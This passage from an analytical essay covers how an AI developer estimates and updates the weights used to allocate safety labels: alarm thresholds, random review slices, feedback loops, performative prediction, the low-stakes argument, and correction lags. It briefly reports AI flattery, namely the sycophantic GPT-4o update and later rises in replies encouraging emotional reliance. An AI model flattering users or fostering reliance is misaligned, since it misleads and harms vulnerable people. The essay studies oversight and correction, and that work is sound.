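If dangerous biology has really doubled and nothing else has changed, expected harm is 52% higher under the old division of labels and 47% higher under the best one. Redividing the labels prevents little of this increase, so the developer should treat a confirmed doubling mainly as a reason to buy more labels.

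### Telling 10 per 100,000 from 20

A developer could raise an alarm when a sample of 100,000 conversations contains 16 or more cases. This threshold gives a false alarm about 5% of the time if the true rate is still 10 per 100,000, and catches a doubling to 20 per 100,000 84% of the time. With only 20,000 conversations, an alarm at five or more cases has about the same risk of a false alarm but catches the doubling just 37% of the time.

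This calculation treats the old rate of 10 as exact. If the old rate also came from a sample, the developer needs about 210,000 conversations in each sample to do equally well.

Classifier errors further increase the number of conversations needed. With 90% sensitivity and one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary conversations, the doubling raises the flagged share only from 109 to 118 per 100,000. Detecting that change takes nearly a million conversations, and the false alarm rate has to stay constant throughout. If people check every flagged conversation, about 110,000 conversations are enough, and they have to read only 120 to 130 of them.

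A developer who tests 50 situations this way will get two or three false alarms at every check. Combining the forecast and the count, as in the table, removes the need to choose a threshold, because a mildly surprising count changes the estimate only slightly.

### Signs that a weight is wrong

Counting the listed situations can't reveal one that is missing from the list, so the developer needs to give the classifier a "none of these" option and track how often the classifier chooses it. If its share grows from 2% to 3% of conversations, the extra traffic is 100 times as common as dangerous biology in the running example. People have to read a sample of that traffic to find out whether it is a new use or an existing one worded differently.

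New clusters are another sign, but a clustering program draws different boundaries each time it runs, which can make an old cluster look new. Clustering old and new conversations together avoids this. With 100,000 of each, a cluster of 200 conversations should contain about 100 new ones if nothing has changed, give or take 7. The 200,000 conversations could fill 1,000 such clusters, and chance alone might produce one with about 122 new conversations, so a cluster with 150 deserves attention.

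Anthropic looks for new uses of Claude after launches. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped Anthropic refine its safety measures and act against accounts that broke its rules.

A change in the flagged share can mean that use has changed or that the classifier is making different mistakes. To find such mistakes, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. They then compared the average score in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, but the disagreements showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat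 statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A surge of interest in that game could therefore look like a rise in dangerous requests. The comparison won't reveal errors that Claude and the classifiers share.

User reports can draw attention to a situation that has almost no weight. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a month, and the developer believes that a situation occurs in one of every million and that the model fails in 5% of those cases. That implies five failures a month, and if users report one failure in ten, the developer should expect one report every two months. If these estimates were right, five independent reports in one month would have about a 1-in-6,000 chance, so at least one of the estimates is almost certainly wrong. An absence of reports is much weaker evidence, since people seldom complain about a reply that flatters them. Expert impressions can also matter.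 After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when its measurements look good.

### Why a random slice has to stay separate

Reviewers usually read conversations that rank as important under the current weights. This finds failures efficiently, but it distorts the next estimate of frequency.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the same problem for software used to allocate police patrols. In their model, one officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day and can record crime only there. The chance of visiting a neighbourhood equals its share of the recorded crimes. If the true crime rates are equal, the long-run shares depend on the starting records and on chance, and the software never detects that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually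 goes to the neighbourhood with the 11% rate every time. Sending the officer to a random neighbourhood each day would reveal the true rates.

Residents' reports reduce the distortion but don't remove it. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the first neighbourhood should get 47.6% of the visits. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46.4% if reports and the officer's discoveries have equal weight, 38% if reports have a tenth of the weight, and 9% if they have a hundredth. The formula also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, but users of a chat model are unlikely to report failures at their true rate.

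Suppose two situations, C and D, are equally severe and equally common, but the developer starts by giving C 80% of the weight when allocating labels. A filter marks possible cases of each, and half of the marked conversations for each situation are real cases. Each month, reviewers read 1,000 marked conversations, 800 for C and 200 for D, and confirm 400 cases of C and 100 of D. If the developer sets the next weights in proportion to these counts, C gets 80% again, and the error continues for as long as the developer uses this method.

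Now suppose D becomes twice as common as C. Then two thirds of the conversations marked as D really are D, and D should get 67% of the weight.

| Months after D doubles | D's weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 58% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 24 | 99.6% |

D stays underweighted for more than half a year, then receives almost all the weight. A developer who checked in month seven would find the weights nearly correct, but only because D's weight was passing through the correct value as it rose.

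A random slice gives the developer the answer in one month. The developer runs the filter on 100,000 conversations drawn at random, and people check all 500 that the filter marks. They find 100 cases of C and 200 of D. These checks use half of the monthly reviews, leaving the other half for conversations chosen for risk. Some of the reviews should also go to unmarked conversations, to find what the filter misses.

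The developer should record the source of every label and set frequency weights from the random slice alone. Inverse-probability weighting can make the risk-based labels usable too, but only for conversations that had some chance of being selected. If the current weights give a situation no chance of being selected, it can appear only in the random slice.

### When the weights change what users do

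A random slice measures current traffic correctly, but the traffic may depend on the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, when a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises once people use that model. Repeated refitting means that each new model minimises the average loss $\ell$ on the data that the last one produced:

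$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

The process has settled when refitting returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call that model a performatively stable point, and they prove that the process always settles if three conditions hold.

- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\gamma$, so it has a single clear minimum.
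- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- The data don't react too strongly. Changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$.

Each round of refitting then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. If any one of the conditions fails, refitting may never settle. In the paper's simplest example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

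A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is 75% heads, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. Forecasting 83% instead raises the frequency of heads to 77%. That forecast is further from the actual frequency, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the coin has become more predictable. Similarly, weights that have stopped changing may not be the ones that cause the least harm.

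The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, whose training loss isn't convex. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, which excludes changes in traffic caused by seasons or outside events. It is still useful to check whether frequency weights meet the theorem's third condition, which here means that a small change in the labels causes only a small change in traffic. The earlier example of requests A and B didn't meet it, because attackers all switched to whichever request had fewer labels, and the allocation swung back and forth.

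Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that refitting on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges on a broader class of problems than refitting on the latest round alone. The last two columns of the table show what happens to A and B if the developer applies this idea by averaging the natural rates and all monthly rates logged so far, instead of using only the latest month's.

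| Month | Failures per million, latest month only | Labels for A and B, averaged rates | Failures per million, averaged rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 909 and 91 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 320 and 680 | 16 |
| 3 | 147 | 535 and 465 | 11 |
| 4 | 20 | 459 and 541 | 11 |

Averaging brings the allocation close to the equal split, which would have produced 10 failures every month. But the average responds slowly to lasting changes. If a rate doubles after twelve steady months, the first month of new data raises the average by only 8%. Averaging therefore suits situations with many adversarial users better than those where ordinary use is growing.

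*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that even under the right conditions, refitting reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice people stop once the updates become small. For frequency weights, it is sensible to stop when another revision would reduce expected harm too little to justify making it.

### When good handling empties the logs

Suppose users make a certain dangerous request 1,000 times per million conversations while the model complies 5% of the time. When compliance drops to 0.5%, most of these users stop asking, and the request rate falls to 10 per million. The developer sets the number of labels in proportion to the square root of the last logged request rate and trains each new model only on the newest labels.

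| Round | Last logged rate per million | Labels | Failure rate | Rate in this round | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 |

The first-round count correctly measures demand while protection is good, but the developer uses it to decide that the protection is no longer necessary. Keeping 1,000 labels in every round would have held failures at 0.05 per million. If the developer keeps old labels in the training data, protection decays more slowly, though it may still weaken as other kinds of data are added.

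The same can happen with people in distress. If the model refuses to talk about suicide, they may take the subject elsewhere, and the logged rate falls although their need hasn't changed. The rate may also fall because the model handles these conversations well and some people need fewer of them. A rising rate doesn't always mean that need has grown, since people may bring more personal problems to a model that discusses them well.

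If a situation's logged rate fell soon after the model's behaviour changed, the developer should keep basing its weight on the older, higher rate until other evidence shows that demand has fallen. New users provide some of that evidence, because they haven't yet learned what the model refuses. If their first-week rate stays at the old level while the overall rate drops, the drop probably reflects what users have learned about the model. New users can differ from existing ones in other ways, so the developer should compare them with earlier groups of new users.

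### The low-stakes argument

If a developer can keep correcting the weights, their initial errors may matter little. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, gave a general version of this argument in 2021. He called a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot do much damage. In such a setting, the developer can train on inputs as they arrive, without foreseeing them. When use changes, the model behaves badly for a while, people label the new cases, and retraining corrects the behaviour before the losses become serious.

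Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, state the condition more precisely. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can gain or lose, $k$ the delay before the model has trained on the latest data, counted in decisions, and $T$ the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system can be kept to the order of

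$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

The loss per decision is then on the order of $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, so it falls to a tenth when the system makes 100 times as many decisions. The setting is low-stakes when the damage the system can do before retraining, roughly $\rho k$, is small compared with everything at stake.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Proofs of such limits usually require a convex loss, so we can only hope that the formula holds for neural networks. The argument also assumes a perfect objective, which means that labelers recognise every failure they see. If they approve of subtly flattering replies, more labels will make the problem worse. Finally, the new cases have to reach the labelers, which again requires a random slice.

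In the running example, a tenfold underestimate of dangerous biology raised expected harm by 37%. If the developer corrects it after five months of a two-year deployment, the average increase over the two years is about 8%. For harms that people can undo or compensate for, this supports putting fewer resources into perfect forecasts and more into fast correction.

The calculation changes if one failure can be a catastrophe. Suppose the service has 100 million conversations a month, and dangerous biology comes up in 10,000 of them. With the right labels, the model fails in one of every 1,000 of these conversations, and one failure in 1,000 leads to an irreversible disaster. The chance of a disaster in five months is then about 5%. The underestimate roughly doubled the failure rate, which raises the chance to about 10%. Retraining in the sixth month lowers only the risk from then on. In the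 formula, the possibility of such a disaster makes $\rho$ so large that the limit gives no useful guarantee.

Acute self-harm risk lies between these cases. A reply that contributes to a death does irreversible harm to that person and their family, but this harm is a small part of the total at stake across the service. Because the formula adds up losses over all decisions, the situation can count as low-stakes. A developer that thinks it owes each user protection from such a failure has no reason to accept that classification.

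Buhl and colleagues try to make the stakes low by design. In their example, an AI agent does research inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a report, and then the data centre is reset. Even so, they don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis. A public chat service has fewer such controls because its replies immediately affect people's lives.

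### How long correction takes

The fastest well-documented correction is the reversal of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI gave the model new instructions two days after completing the release, and it had fully reversed the update after about four days. But OpenAI had caused the problem by changing the model, and it still had a better earlier version. When users change and the model doesn't, there may be no earlier version that handles the new use well.

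OpenAI's work on emotional distress is a better test. On 2 May 2025 it acknowledged the growth in requests for personal advice. In August it made GPT-5 the default model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. OpenAI made a larger correction on 3 October, when it updated the default model again. It estimated that in recent traffic this update cut undesired replies by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% where users showed emotional reliance.

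Five months passed between public recognition of the change in use and the retrained model. The lag from the change to the retrained model was longer, since the use had been growing for up to a year before May. These dates are only a rough guide, because personal advice and mental health emergencies overlap only partly, and OpenAI doesn't report when it started collecting the relevant labels. One company's experience also isn't enough to establish a typical lag.

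Sampling can explain very little of the delay. At 100 million conversations a month, it takes about 43 minutes to collect the 100,000 conversations needed to detect a doubling. Most of the delay probably came from recognising that the use mattered, defining good replies and training the model. OpenAI involved more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies and rated the models' answers. A developer could shorten the delay most by having definitions and expert reviewers ready for severe situations before their rates rise.

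A correction may not last, either. The rate of replies that encouraged emotional reliance rose by a factor of about 2.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI had already added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, so testing for a known problem doesn't by itself prevent the rate from rising again.

Over five months, the service in the example would handle 50,000 conversations about dangerous biology and 500,000 with signs of acute self-harm risk under the old weights. For these situations, the developer needs a remedy that works within hours, such as changing the model's instructions, switching off a feature, or sending conversations to a safer model, as OpenAI now does with some sensitive ones. The developer also has to set the initial weights for these situations high enough to cover the months until a retrained model is ready. A staged release reduces the number of people exposed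 before then.
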